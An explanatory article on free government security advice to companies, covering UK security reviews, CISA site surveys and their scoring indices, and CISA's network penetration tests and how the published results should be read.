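# Free government security advisers and vulnerability assessments for private companies

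## What free government security advice is and why states offer it

Several governments offer security advice to private companies at little or no cost. Government staff or government-approved consultants visit offices and factories, test computer networks, publish guidance and pass on what intelligence agencies know about attackers. Companies take part voluntarily and have no legal obligation to follow the recommendations. The American and British services initially focused on critical infrastructure, meaning assets and systems, such as power grids and waterworks, whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. The UK has since extended its services to technology firms because foreign governments try to steal what those firms invent.

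North Product Design, a firm in north-west England that turns clients' ideas into prototypes, took up free government security advice when it wanted work from the defence company BAE Systems. Two security experts spent a full day at its studio. When they asked the staff "so who are we?", the staff realised that nobody had checked the visitors' identification. *North Product Design* (2025), a case study by Innovate UK Business Connect, reports that the firm then fitted coded locks, began signing visitors in, locked away clients' documents and prototypes, ran background checks on employees and prospective clients, and wrote a policy for travel abroad. The firm also won contracts from BAE, which the case study puts at 15% of the year's revenue in one place and 15% of the year's profits in another. Innovate UK, the government agency behind the scheme, had reason to publicise a happy customer,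 so the case shows what the service does but is weaker evidence of its value.

Under the Secure Innovation Security Reviews scheme, a company pays £500 and the government pays £2,500, according to *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews* (2025), a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland. The company gets a site visit and a report with tailored recommendations, which it can choose not to follow. There is a follow-up after six months to see what has improved.

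The American equivalent is free to the company. A Protective Security Advisor, a field employee of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), briefly walks through the site and discusses its security with the owner (CISA, 2023). The owner then receives a short report listing good practices worth keeping, the site's vulnerabilities, and at least one possible remedy for each. CISA's *Security Assessment at First Entry* calls these remedies "purely voluntary".

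The visitors in both countries look at protective security, meaning the measures that guard an organisation's people, sites, information and systems against hostile acts. UK Government Security's *Protective security* divides these measures into three parts. Physical security covers locks, fences and cameras, personnel security covers whom the organisation hires and what access it gives them, and cyber security covers its computers and networks. Each part depends on the others. *Advice & Guidance*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), gives the example of an expensive swipe-card and PIN system, which does little good if the company hands out passes without proper checks or if an attacker can bypass the system remotely.

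### Advice, assessment, audit and inspection

People use the words *advice*, *assessment*, *audit* and *inspection* loosely. *Advice* is a recommendation that the recipient may take or leave, such as a web page on choosing locks, and the person who gives it may know nothing about the particular company. In an *assessment*, somebody examines one organisation by walking its site, questioning its staff or probing its network, and reports the weaknesses without giving a pass or fail. In an *audit against a standard*, the examiner compares the organisation with a fixed list of requirements and decides whether it passes. An organisation that fails may lose a customer, but it breaks no law by failing. In an *inspection*, an official who enforces a legal duty checks whether a company meets it, and a company that falls short can face a penalty.

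By the definitions above, the day at North Product Design was an assessment, although Innovate UK Business Connect calls it an "in-depth audit". The reviewers used a framework written by government agencies, but they gave the firm recommendations but no verdict. The firm then went on to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic cyber security, which is closer to an audit. For the first level, the company fills in a questionnaire about itself. For the second, which North Product Design had yet to reach, an independent auditor checks the company.

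The difference between advisers and inspectors affects how frank a company will be. A factory manager has good reason to show an adviser a door that never locks, and equally good reason to keep an inspector away from it. CISA employs both. Its *Security Advisors* lists Protective Security Advisors and Chemical Security Inspectors among the staff of each region, and its *Region 9*, on one of those regional offices, lists "outreach, assessments and inspections" together. The inspectors enforced anti-terrorism rules at sites that held dangerous chemicals, until Congress let the legal authority for those rules lapse in July 2023. Denis Calderone, the technology chief of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency* that CISA is close to finishing rules that will require infrastructure operators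 to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Some companies may then be more careful about what they tell CISA's advisers.

### The agencies

CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), assesses companies at their request. Its *Critical Infrastructure Assessments* describes the work as voluntary and "nonregulatory". DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Vulnerability Assessments* used the same wording and described the same field advisers in 2016, two years before Congress created CISA.

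NPSA is part of MI5, the UK's domestic security service. According to MI5's *Protective security*, NPSA was created in 2023, when it replaced a body that had dealt mainly with critical infrastructure, and it now advises businesses and universities more widely on physical and personnel security. MI5's legal task is to protect national security and to safeguard the country's economic well-being against threats from abroad, and it has no power to fine companies for poor security.

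The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers the third part of protective security. It is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ the functions of intercepting communications and providing "advice and assistance" on cryptography and the protection of information. UK law also imposes duties on network security, but other bodies enforce them. One of those bodies, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes NCSC as the technical authority that monitors incidents, issues warnings and gives the regulators technical support.

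Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), warns companies about espionage and sabotage and advises them on countermeasures. Under German law, it has no police powers and cannot issue orders, so companies decide for themselves how to respond.

### Why the service is free

Private companies own most critical infrastructure in the United States, and CISA concludes that its assessments can work only if the owners cooperate. Offering help is also simpler than issuing orders, because an adviser needs only an invitation, while orders need legislation, inspectors and a rule that fits thousands of different sites. The state benefits too. On a first visit, according to CISA's *Assist Visits*, the adviser builds a relationship between the department and the owner, explains why the facility matters to its sector, and introduces the other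 services. The earlier DHS programme pooled its assessment results to compare sites and analyse risk across the country. A fee would keep some owners away and leave gaps in that analysis.

States also know things about attackers that companies do not. NPSA bases its guidance on its own research and MI5's understanding of the threat. In IT Brew's *Q&A* (2026), Aaron Warner, who runs ProCircular, an American firm that helps companies through breaches, describes calling the FBI during an incident. An agent who specialised in the suspected group might tell him that it had stolen data in a dozen earlier attacks but had switched in the last three months to locking files for ransom. His team could then stop hunting for stolen data. The agent might also know whether the attack was a one-off or part of a campaign. If it was part of a campaign, ProCircular could warn another 100 or 200 likely targets.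 Warner says this help has "eroded quite a bit" as the FBI has moved cyber agents to other work. His firm now buys more commercial threat intelligence, which he says cannot replace some of those contacts. He has a commercial interest in free federal help, but his example is specific and plausible.

A breach can also harm people outside the company. In *Minister Lloyd speech on software security and cyber resilience*, the UK's digital economy minister, Liz Lloyd (2026), recalled the September 2025 ransomware attack on a software supplier to airports across Europe. The attackers did not hit any airport directly, but check-in systems failed and thousands of travellers were stuck. Lloyd put the cost of cyber breaches to the UK at about £15 billion a year, around 0.5% of GDP. That figure does not separate the breached organisations' own losses from losses to everyone else, and the argument for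 public money depends on the latter.

The harm a breach could do to outsiders is a sound reason for the state to care about a company's security, but it supports subsidising or requiring protection at least as strongly as it supports free advice. Suppose an alarm system costs £50,000 and lowers the chance of a serious breach by ten percentage points, and the breach would cost the company £300,000 and other people £2 million. The company's expected saving is £30,000, so it does not buy the alarm, although the expected saving for everyone together is £230,000. A free adviser who recommends the alarm does not change these numbers. The advice helps only if the company had misjudged its own risk. If the alarm would really cut the chance by twenty points, for example, the company's expected saving is £60,000 and it should buy.

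One such company is Intanify, a small British firm that uses AI to help businesses manage their data, brands and other intangible assets. It was already proud of its cyber security when it had a review under the same scheme as North Product Design. But in Innovate UK Business Connect's *Intanify* (2025), its chief executive called the conversations about state-sponsored threats "eye-opening", and the company rewrote its risk register afterwards.

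All three reasons apply to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Such a company most needs to guard its model weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that are set in training and make up the model. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing and scarce expertise, but copying them takes neither. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and study how it works. A state that is behind in AI could save years of research this way, or use the model for espionage and cyberattacks without the developer seeing how it is used. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place. Much of the damage would fall on people outside the company, and an intelligence agency may have the best information about who is trying to steal the weights. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, spoke of "industrial-scale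 theft" of science and technology when he introduced NPSA.

These free services depend on government budgets. IT Brew reports that CISA's funding fell 17%, from almost $2.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to just under $2.4 billion in 2026. On 1 September 2026, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that the agency's regional staff would stop performing six assessments, which he attributed to workload concerns. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, in a summary under the same headline, gives CISA's stated reason as redundancy. The six cover resilience to cyberattack (in a longer and a shorter version), readiness for ransomware, incident management, dependence on outside suppliers, and cyber infrastructure. They do not include the physical site survey. CISA now points companies to a published set of performance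 goals. Calderone notes that older versions of the open-source software behind the assessments remain available, so a company can still assess itself, but without an adviser to interpret the answers.

### From offer to effect

Free government security advice stops an attacker only if the service reaches the right companies, the assessor finds the real weaknesses, the company acts on them, and its action works. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, given that the earlier ones had, one in sixteen of the companies that needed help would end up safer.

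A service that waits for companies to ask for help has trouble reaching the right ones, because those that ask are often already worried about security. The UK offered 500 security reviews to whoever applied first, which is a poor way to find the firms that foreign states most want to steal from. NPSA names critical infrastructure, government and "other high risk, sensitive sectors" as its core customers. Its list of infrastructure sectors includes data centres but not AI developers as such. Outsiders cannot easily check which companies these services reach. NPSA is exempt from freedom of information requests, and Calderone points out that no public data show how many American operators used the assessments that CISA has just ended, or what effect they had. He doubts that the regional staff could ever have reached the country's 50,000 small water utilities.

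Whether an assessment finds the real weaknesses depends on its method and on who chose the assessor. Bennet's *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (2026) describes two critical infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to attack their networks as an enemy would. In one, the testers took over several workstations, widened their access and moved to other systems without the security team noticing. The other organisation's team caught the initial intrusion. A questionnaire could hardly have exposed the first organisation's problem, since its staff did not know of it. On the British scheme, the company picks its own reviewer from several candidates. Intanify chose the one with the best "culture-fit", and Data Revival, an AI start-up that structures chemical archives, picked the head of a private consultancy partly for the rapport in their first meetings, according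 to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Data Revival* (2025). Rapport may make a founder more candid, but it may also lead companies to choose the reviewer least likely to tell them anything unpleasant.

In these British cases, companies acted on the advice largely for commercial reasons. Data Revival's founder said that showing the review to investors was "like shooting fish in a barrel". Intanify used its report to satisfy a large American client and saved some weeks. Commercial motives can get a company to do the dull work of changing passwords and permissions, but they give it more reason to get a report than to fix security weaknesses.

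The published cases provide the least evidence about the last link. All three companies can count contracts or investment, but none reports an attack that its new measures stopped. A company that has introduced coded locks and a visitors' book usually cannot tell whether a foreign intelligence service ever meant to target it, or would have come through the door.

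## How a CISA adviser surveys a site

An owner who wants more than a short walk-through can ask CISA for a site survey. A Protective Security Advisor goes through a long questionnaire with the facility's managers, and software called the Infrastructure Survey Tool (IST) turns the answers into scores that the owner can compare with those of similar sites. DHS began these surveys in 2009. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, devised the scoring and published the method, so outsiders can see how an answer about a fence, for example, contributes to a score between 0 and 100.

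### First contact and the Assist Visit

A survey can start with the local adviser, whose job includes contacting the owners of important facilities, or with an owner who writes to CISA. According to a CISA page from 2020, advisers also help secure events such as the Super Bowl and presidential inaugurations, act as go-betweens for companies and officials after a disaster, arrange training on homemade bombs, and assess sites jointly with the FBI.

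The first meeting is an Assist Visit. In a briefing, CISA calls these visits "the cornerstone of voluntary outreach" and notes that other services often follow. For a county fairground, a small clinic or a church that opens only at weekends, CISA suggests only a short walk-through next, called the Security Assessment at First Entry. A power station or a large factory is a better candidate for the full survey.

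### What the adviser asks

A survey takes between four hours and two days, depending on the size and complexity of the facility, according to Argonne's account of the method, *Protective Measures Index and Vulnerability Index* (2013), by Petit, Bassett, Buehring and colleagues. The more recent CISA briefing gives two full days as typical. The adviser meets the managers responsible for security, operations, utilities and cyber security. In 2013 a specially trained National Guard team sometimes did the survey instead.

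The questionnaire has 23 sections. CISA's *Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2023) groups the subject matter into six areas:

| Area | What the adviser asks about |
|---|---|
| Physical security | Fences, gates, vehicle barriers, cameras, intrusion alarms, parking, entry controls, lighting, and the building's doors, windows and walls |
| Security force | Number of guards, their equipment and training, their written instructions, and the command centre |
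| Security management | Whether there is a security manager and a written plan, background checks, and procedures for suspicious packages and sensitive information |
| Information sharing | Exchange of threat information with federal, state and local agencies, and written agreements with neighbours or contractors |
| Protective measures | Earlier vulnerability assessments, measures added in the past year, and extra steps for times of higher threat |
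| Dependencies | Reliance on outside electricity, gas, water, communications, transport and other supplies, and the backups for each |

Most of the questions have factual answers, so two advisers who visit the same site should record much the same thing. For example, the adviser asks whether a fence surrounds the facility rather than rating the perimeter from one to five. If a site has several kinds of fence, the adviser records the weakest.

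The questions draw on manuals about protecting buildings from terrorist attacks, security industry handbooks, and criteria for federal buildings. They also touch on cyber security, but slides that two advisers presented in May 2025 (CISA 2025) do not list cyber weaknesses among the subjects on which a site is compared with its peers. CISA tests networks through separate services.

After the visit, the answers go through six checks. The software rejects questionnaires with required answers missing. An analyst from DHS or the National Guard then looks for inconsistencies, a second analyst approves or rejects the first one's changes, and the adviser confirms the result. Another group of experts reviews the data, and a final check during scoring makes sure the database holds the right answers. These checks make surveys more consistent, but they cannot catch a manager who falsely claims that guards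 patrol every night unless the adviser noticed something during the visit.

### From answers to the Protective Measures Index

The Protective Measures Index (PMI) is a score for how many protective measures a facility has and how much experts think each one matters. At the lowest level, a measure counts as 100 if the facility has it and 0 if it does not. The software multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results for the group. The total then becomes a single entry in a larger group, and the software repeats the sum. At the end five component scores remain, and the software combines them:

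PMI = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is a component score between 0 and 100, and each w is that component's weight. The five weights add up to 1, so the PMI also lies between 0 and 100.

The table below uses the illustrative weights that Petit and colleagues published, with scores for an invented factory. The "after" columns show the factory once its owner has appointed a security manager, written a security plan and started background checks on staff, with nothing else changed.

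| Component | Weight | Score before (invented) | Points before | Score after (invented) | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | 0.271 | 60 | 16.26 | 60 | 16.26 |
| Security management | 0.305 | 40 | 12.20 | 70 | 21.35 |
| Security force | 0.244 | 50 | 12.20 | 50 | 12.20 |
| Information sharing | 0.101 | 20 | 2.02 | 20 | 2.02 |
| Security activity history | 0.079 | 10 | 0.79 | 10 | 0.79 |
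| **PMI** | 1.000 | | **43.47** | | **52.62** |

The new manager, plan and background checks raise the PMI by just over nine points, with no change to physical security. If the owner had instead bought better gates and alarms that raised the physical security score from 60 to 70, the PMI would have risen by 2.71 points. The physical security score would have to reach about 94 to produce the same gain as the new manager, plan and checks.

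The weights come from experts' judgements, mostly those of the advisers. The experts ranked the items in a group, gave the most important one 100 and gave each of the others a lower or equal number. They then discussed their numbers and could change them, before Argonne combined the numbers and divided each by the total. Security management got 100 out of a total of 327.86, which gives the weight of 0.305. Argonne also spent several days collecting judgements from senior security managers in a professional society in the Chicago area, and their weights broadly agreed with the advisers'. This shows that security professionals think alike about what matters, but comparing the weights with records of which facilities attackers got into would have been a stronger test.

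Weights also change with the threat and the type of site. Parking makes up 8% of the physical security score for a general threat but 13% for a vehicle bomb. The security force counts for 22% of the index at a hospital facing a vehicle bomb and for less than 8% at a mortuary. Argonne obtained weights in every sector for a general threat, a home-made bomb and a vehicle bomb, and let each sector's representatives add other threats they thought relevant. A research laboratory worried mainly about spies would want its own weights, because a truck barrier does little against an employee who copies files.

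### The Resilience Measurement Index

The second score, the Resilience Measurement Index (RMI), concerns how well a facility would cope once something had gone wrong. *Resilience Measurement Index* (2013), by Petit, Bassett, Black and colleagues, describes the same kind of weighted sum with four components:

RMI = 0.315 × preparedness + 0.291 × mitigation measures + 0.236 × response capabilities + 0.158 × recovery mechanisms

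Preparedness covers planning and awareness of hazards. Mitigation measures include flood-resistant construction, a second site and backup supplies. Response capabilities cover the people and agreements a facility can call on in an emergency, and recovery mechanisms cover how quickly it could return to normal. In an example that again uses invented numbers, a factory scores 50, 30, 40 and 60 on the four. Its RMI is 15.75 + 8.73 + 9.44 + 9.48 = 43.40. If a second water supply raises the mitigation score from 30 to 50, the RMI becomes 49.22.

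The software adjusts the RMI to the site. If hurricanes do not usually occur there, it gives them a weight of zero and raises the weights of the other natural hazards to compensate. A facility scores best on dependencies if it has none.

### What a rise in the score proves

A higher PMI score shows that, according to its managers' answers, a facility has more protective measures than before, or ones that the experts rate more highly. It does not show that an attack has become less likely to succeed. The Vulnerability Index does not measure that likelihood either, because it is just 100 minus the PMI. Petit and colleagues say that it is related to the chance of a successful attack but does not correspond precisely to it. Even a facility with a vulnerability score of zero may be vulnerable.

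The bigger problem is that a weighted sum lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another, while an attacker needs only one way in. Petit and colleagues describe an imaginary facility with a PMI of 50.81 and a chain-link fence all the way round. Under their rules, the fence score drops to zero if neither the facility nor its most important areas are fully enclosed, but with their weights this would lower the PMI by only about 1.5 points. Replacing the whole fence with concrete would add about half a point. Someone who walked in through a gap in the fence would avoid the gates and the entrance guard, yet both would still add to the score.

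The resilience score has the same weakness. The imaginary facility in *Resilience Measurement Index* scores 41.04, although losing its water supply would stop all of its core operations.

For these reasons the component scores and the individual answers are more useful than the total. Argonne uses the index to compare similar facilities, so a PMI of 55 means little until the owner knows what other sites of the same type score. A facility with a low score may have no reason to spend more on security if it is in a quiet place where an attack would do little harm. Petit and colleagues also warn that adding a measure may raise the index without making the facility safer if the measure does not suit the site or does not work properly. When they scored the protections that the New York City Police Department had recommended for high-risk buildings, security management came out at 83 and the security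 force at 94. Physical security was the weakest component, partly because office buildings in New York have no fences.

Making one site harder to attack does not always make the country safer, because an attacker may choose another site instead. This matters more to the government than to the owner, who still benefits if the attacker goes elsewhere.

### The report, the dashboard and the follow-up

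The owner gets a written report on the facility, its possible vulnerabilities and options for dealing with them. An online dashboard shows each score as a bar, with dots marking the lowest, average and highest scores among similar facilities CISA has surveyed. Since CISA surveys only facilities that ask, this average may be higher than the average for the whole sector, so a site just below it could still be ahead of most of its competitors.

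The dashboard also lets the owner try out changes. A manager can switch the answer on background checks from "no" to "yes" and see at once how much the PMI would rise. This can help to persuade a finance director or to choose between two measures of similar cost, but the dashboard does not show what a measure costs. It also encourages owners to look for points, and the invented factory shows how many points paperwork can bring.

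The weaknesses CISA's advisers commonly find are often basic. Examples in CISA's 2025 slides include facilities with no designated security manager, no written security or emergency plans, no alarms or cameras, and no background checks on employees. An experienced adviser could spot most of these in an hour. The full survey adds a systematic record and a comparison with similar sites.

The CISA fact sheet lists "tracking progress" among the purposes of the survey but gives no date for a return visit. Until someone surveys the site again, its scores reflect its condition on the day the adviser visited. Federal auditors have examined what owners do with the results and how late some of the reports arrived.

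### Protecting what the company hands over

A completed survey lists a facility's weakest points, so the owner can ask DHS to treat it as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), a legal category for information that companies share voluntarily with the federal government for homeland security purposes. According to the CISA slides, PCII is exempt from release under federal, state and local disclosure laws and may not be used in civil litigation or for regulatory purposes.

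To qualify for PCII protection, the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure. The company must also attest that it submitted the information voluntarily, that the information is not normally public, and that it is not submitting it in place of something a regulation requires. The last condition keeps a company from using PCII to avoid a mandatory disclosure. A regulator can still find the same problem, such as a broken lock, during its own inspection, but PCII gives a manager one less reason to keep quiet in front of an adviser.

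DHS told owners in 2020 that it could share Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) with authorised officials at every level of government who had a valid need to know it. The department uses survey data to plan for special events and manage incidents. By 2016 it was also producing reports on the common vulnerabilities of all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, for federal, state and local partners only.

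PCII rules restrict courts, regulators and members of the public who request documents, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service that broke into the database from using what it found. For a company worried mainly about a state actor (a government, or a group working for one, that spies, steals or sabotages), the security of DHS's own computers matters at least as much as PCII status.

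### Fewer staff, then a hiring drive

CISA's advisers work from ten regional offices that cover the country. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the agency's staff fell 28%, from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress in March 2026 that the number had dropped again during a DHS shutdown, but he gave no new figure. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more positions.

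These totals do not separate the advisers from other staff, so we can't tell from them how much longer an owner now waits for a visit. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner asked whether the cuts had weakened CISA's support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out how CISA's workforce had changed by position and location over five years. They said little was known about the effect on its services.

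By then the administration had changed course. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported that CISA planned to hire 329 "mission-critical" staff and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of June. In the same month the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026), the White House later announced that CISA had waived limits on its hiring, had added more than 200 people and expected more than 400 others in the coming months. About 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance in September. If 600 people join and nobody else leaves, the agency will have about 3,000 staff, some 300 fewer than in January 2025. The real number would be lower because of the losses in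 early 2026. New advisers would also need time to learn the questionnaire and get to know the owners in their area.

The survey's future also depends on a review that CISA announced on 26 October 2026 with a new strategy, *CISA 2030*. The agency will start reviewing its core services within 60 days, by 25 December, and produce a plan for carrying out the strategy within 180 days. A progress report is due within a year. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026) reports that CISA promises in the strategy to equip advisers in all ten regions to support both cyber and physical security.

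But MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that CISA also intends to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage. Argonne designed both of the survey's indices to cover all hazards, from floods to bombs, and to work in every sector. CISA has not said which services will get fewer resources, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which cites reporting by Nextgov. September's cuts to the free assessments did not include the site survey. CISA also wants to use infrastructure data to decide where to put its resources, and the surveys are one way to collect it. The agency could keep the questionnaire but offer it to fewer sites.

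## How CISA tests a company's network

CISA offers companies network tests of varying depth. The simplest is a software scan that checks from outside whether a company's internet-facing systems have known flaws. The risk and vulnerability assessment (RVA) goes further, with testers trying to break into an organisation's network with its consent and reporting what worked. In the most intensive test, a team of hackers spends months trying to get in and stay unnoticed. CISA publishes combined results from these tests, but its documents are inconsistent about what the percentages measure.

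### From automated scans to red teams

For a scan, a company gives CISA a list of its public internet addresses. CISA's software contacts each address at regular intervals, records which programs respond, and checks them against a catalogue of known flaws. This can reveal an outdated mail server, for example. But the scanner does not break in, so it cannot show what an intruder could reach from that server or whether an administrator's password is easy to guess.

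CISA studied 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations enrolled in the scanning service between 2022 and 2024. It found significant progress since it introduced its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of basic protections (Smith, 2025, *New CISA Report Reveals Improved Cybersecurity Across CI Sector*). These organisations had volunteered for scanning and regularly received lists of their own flaws, so the scans may have helped them more than the goals did.

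CISA also gives away the Cyber Security Evaluation Tool, software that takes a company's staff through questionnaires about its defences. This suits a company that would rather not show its weaknesses to the government. However, nobody checks the answers, and since the cuts of September 2026 fewer companies can get an adviser's help with the questions.

RVA testers look for the easiest ways in. A red team imitates a capable enemy with a particular goal and tries to avoid detection, because the exercise also tests the defenders.

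| Service | Who can use it | Typical time | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | Infrastructure operators and public bodies that enrol | Continuous | Regular reports, usually weekly, of known flaws visible from the internet |
| Self-assessment software | Anyone | A few hours to several days | Scores and a list of gaps, based on its own answers |
| Risk and vulnerability assessment | Federal civilian agencies, high-priority infrastructure operators, and some state, local, tribal and territorial bodies | About two weeks of testing | A report on what worked, with recommended fixes in order of risk |
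| Red-team exercise | A small number of organisations that ask and that CISA accepts | Weeks to months | An account of how far the team got and what the defenders noticed |

### How a risk and vulnerability assessment works

An organisation asks for an RVA by writing to CISA, but a request does not guarantee a test. CISA offers the service only to the groups in the table, according to its analysis of the fiscal 2023 tests (CISA, 2024). The US Coast Guard runs the same kind of test on ports and other maritime infrastructure.

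As in any penetration test, CISA and the organisation first agree which networks the testers may attack and at what hours, which methods are off limits, and whom to call if something breaks. Without the owner's permission, the testers would be committing a crime. The organisation can also discuss which tests to include. In its analysis of the fiscal 2021 tests, CISA (2022) lists attacks on the network, tests of web applications and wireless networks, attempts to trick employees, reviews of how servers and databases are set up, and checks on whether defenders detect and respond to an attack.

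In the remote phase, the testers work from outside the network, as a foreign hacker would. They email employees links to fake login pages, probe public websites for flaws, and look for default passwords still in use. In its analysis of the fiscal 2020 tests, CISA (2021) noted that programmers sometimes leave a password in code that anyone can read online.

During the on-site phase, the testers typically connect to the internal network, which shows what a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside could do. They often start with an ordinary user's access and try to gain an administrator's. Computers store passwords in scrambled form, called hashes, and some Windows systems accept the hash itself as proof of identity. A tester who copies an administrator's hash from one machine can therefore log in to others without learning the password, a technique called "pass the hash". The testers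 then look for sensitive files, often on shared drives with overly broad permissions, and copy a small amount of data out of the network to prove they can.

CISA's testers try not to disrupt operations, so they avoid malware and mostly use tools already on the organisation's computers. Some state hackers also work this way, but they do it to look like normal users. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, logs in with stolen credentials and uses ordinary administrative tools. CISA describes one case in which the group entered a water utility's network with an administrator's credentials. Over nine months it moved between several servers and copied data from the utility's file server.

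After the test, the organisation gets a report with a summary for executives, the specific findings, possible fixes, and the technical details of each route the testers took. CISA ranks the fixes by risk, using the findings and what it knows about current threats.

### From findings to fixes

CISA sorts the testers' methods using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue has 14 *tactics*, the aims an attacker has at different stages, such as getting in, gaining more privileges or moving to another computer. Each tactic has a list of *techniques*, the ways to achieve that aim. "Valid Accounts", for example, means using a login that already works, such as a former employee's account that nobody closed. The fiscal 2023 results cover 11 tactics and leave out the attacker's research and preparation beforehand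 and any damage at the end.

One technique can appear under several tactics. A stolen administrator password may get an attacker in, let them return later, give them more privileges, and make their activity look legitimate, so ATT&CK lists using such a password under all four corresponding tactics. A technique that is the most common one under several tactics may therefore reflect a few passwords that the testers reused.

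The remedies are the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, recommend to every organisation. The two agencies drew the goals from existing security frameworks and chose practices that counter the most common and harmful methods of attack. CISA's published analyses list the relevant goals under each tactic instead of each technique, so readers have to match them to particular findings. The table matches goals to four typical findings.

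| Finding | ATT&CK technique | Performance goal |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee's login still works | Valid Accounts | Revoke credentials when employees leave |
| An employee types a password into a fake login page | Spearphishing Link | Require a second proof of identity that a fake page cannot capture, such as a physical security key |
| A public website runs software with a known flaw | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Fix known vulnerabilities |
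| A hash from one computer opens many others | Pass the Hash | Use a different password on each system, and divide the network into separate parts |

In the fiscal 2023 analysis, testers collected data mainly from files on shared drives. For this tactic, the analysis recommends monitoring access, encrypting data, and classifying sensitive files. It lists the more obvious fix, letting fewer people open the folder, under other tactics, so a company that reads only the advice for its own problem could miss it.

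### What the percentages measure

CISA and the Coast Guard carried out 143 tests in fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), according to both the analysis and CISA's notice releasing it. The accompanying infographic, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results*, gives 145, with no explanation for the difference.

Valid accounts were the most common way in, at about 41%, followed by links in deceptive emails at 26%, password cracking at 9%, and flaws in public-facing applications at about 6%. The Coast Guard's own tests help to explain why valid accounts came first. It found default passwords at 94.4% of the organisations it tested, and in 89% of its tests it cracked password hashes to reach the accounts that control a whole Windows network.

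The Coast Guard's figures are shares of the organisations tested, whereas the 41% is a share of successful attempts. The infographic calls each percentage a technique's "success rate" across 145 assessments. CISA's infographic for fiscal 2021, *FY21 RVA Results*, states that testers used valid accounts to get in during 51.5% of that year's tests. But CISA's full analyses for both years describe the same figures as shares of *successful attempts*.

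Arithmetic shows that the full analyses are right to treat the fiscal 2023 percentages as shares of successful entries rather than of organisations. The percentages for all the ways in add up to 100, whereas shares of organisations could add up to much more, since testers can get into one organisation in several ways. The smallest percentage listed is 0.31%, but a single test out of 145 would be 0.69%. All the figures fit a total of 327 successful entries, 135 of which used valid accounts.

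The example below uses invented numbers to show why the difference matters. Testers examine ten companies in each of two years, and each method of breaking in works at most once per company.

| Way in | Year 1: companies entered | Year 1: share of entries | Year 2: companies entered | Year 2: share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts | 8 of 10 | 50% | 8 of 10 | 33% |
| Deceptive emails | 6 of 10 | 38% | 10 of 10 | 42% |
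| Flaw in a public website | 2 of 10 | 13% | 6 of 10 | 25% |
| Total entries | 16 | | 24 | |

Valid accounts work at 80% of the companies in both years, but their share of entries falls from 50% to 33% because companies became worse at stopping the other methods of entry. The smaller share doesn't mean that companies got better at managing passwords.

In the real figures, if CISA's testers used valid accounts to get into each organisation no more than once, the technique worked at 135 of the 143. If they got into some organisations through several accounts, it worked at fewer. The published percentages don't show which happened. Neither reading gives an ordinary success rate, which would require counting failed attempts. The fiscal 2023 analysis also doesn't include the number of organisations that kept the testers out altogether.

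Some journalists made a bigger mistake and took the testers for real attackers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers had used valid accounts in two in five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure that year. The Record's headline on the fiscal 2022 tests said that valid credentials were involved in most cyberattacks on governments and critical infrastructure. The figures describe what worked for authorized government testers looking for the easiest way in, and criminals and spies may choose other methods.

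### Whether the same weaknesses recur

CISA has published analyses of these tests since fiscal 2020. In October 2025, CISA's *Cyber Assessments* still listed the fiscal 2023 edition as the newest, although two more fiscal years had ended. The table compares three years. CISA does not publish the numbers of successful entries, but they can be calculated from its percentages. For fiscal 2020, 51 is the smallest total consistent with those percentages.

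| | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 37 | 112 | 143 |
| Successful entries (calculated) | 51 | 136 | 327 |
| Valid accounts, share of entries | 11.8% | 51.5% | 41.3% |
| Links in deceptive emails, share of entries | 49% | 36% | 26.3% |
| Valid accounts, share of successful attempts to gain more privileges | 37.5% | 47.4% | 44.7% |
| Pass the hash, share of successful moves between computers | 29.8% | 27.3% | 26.6% |

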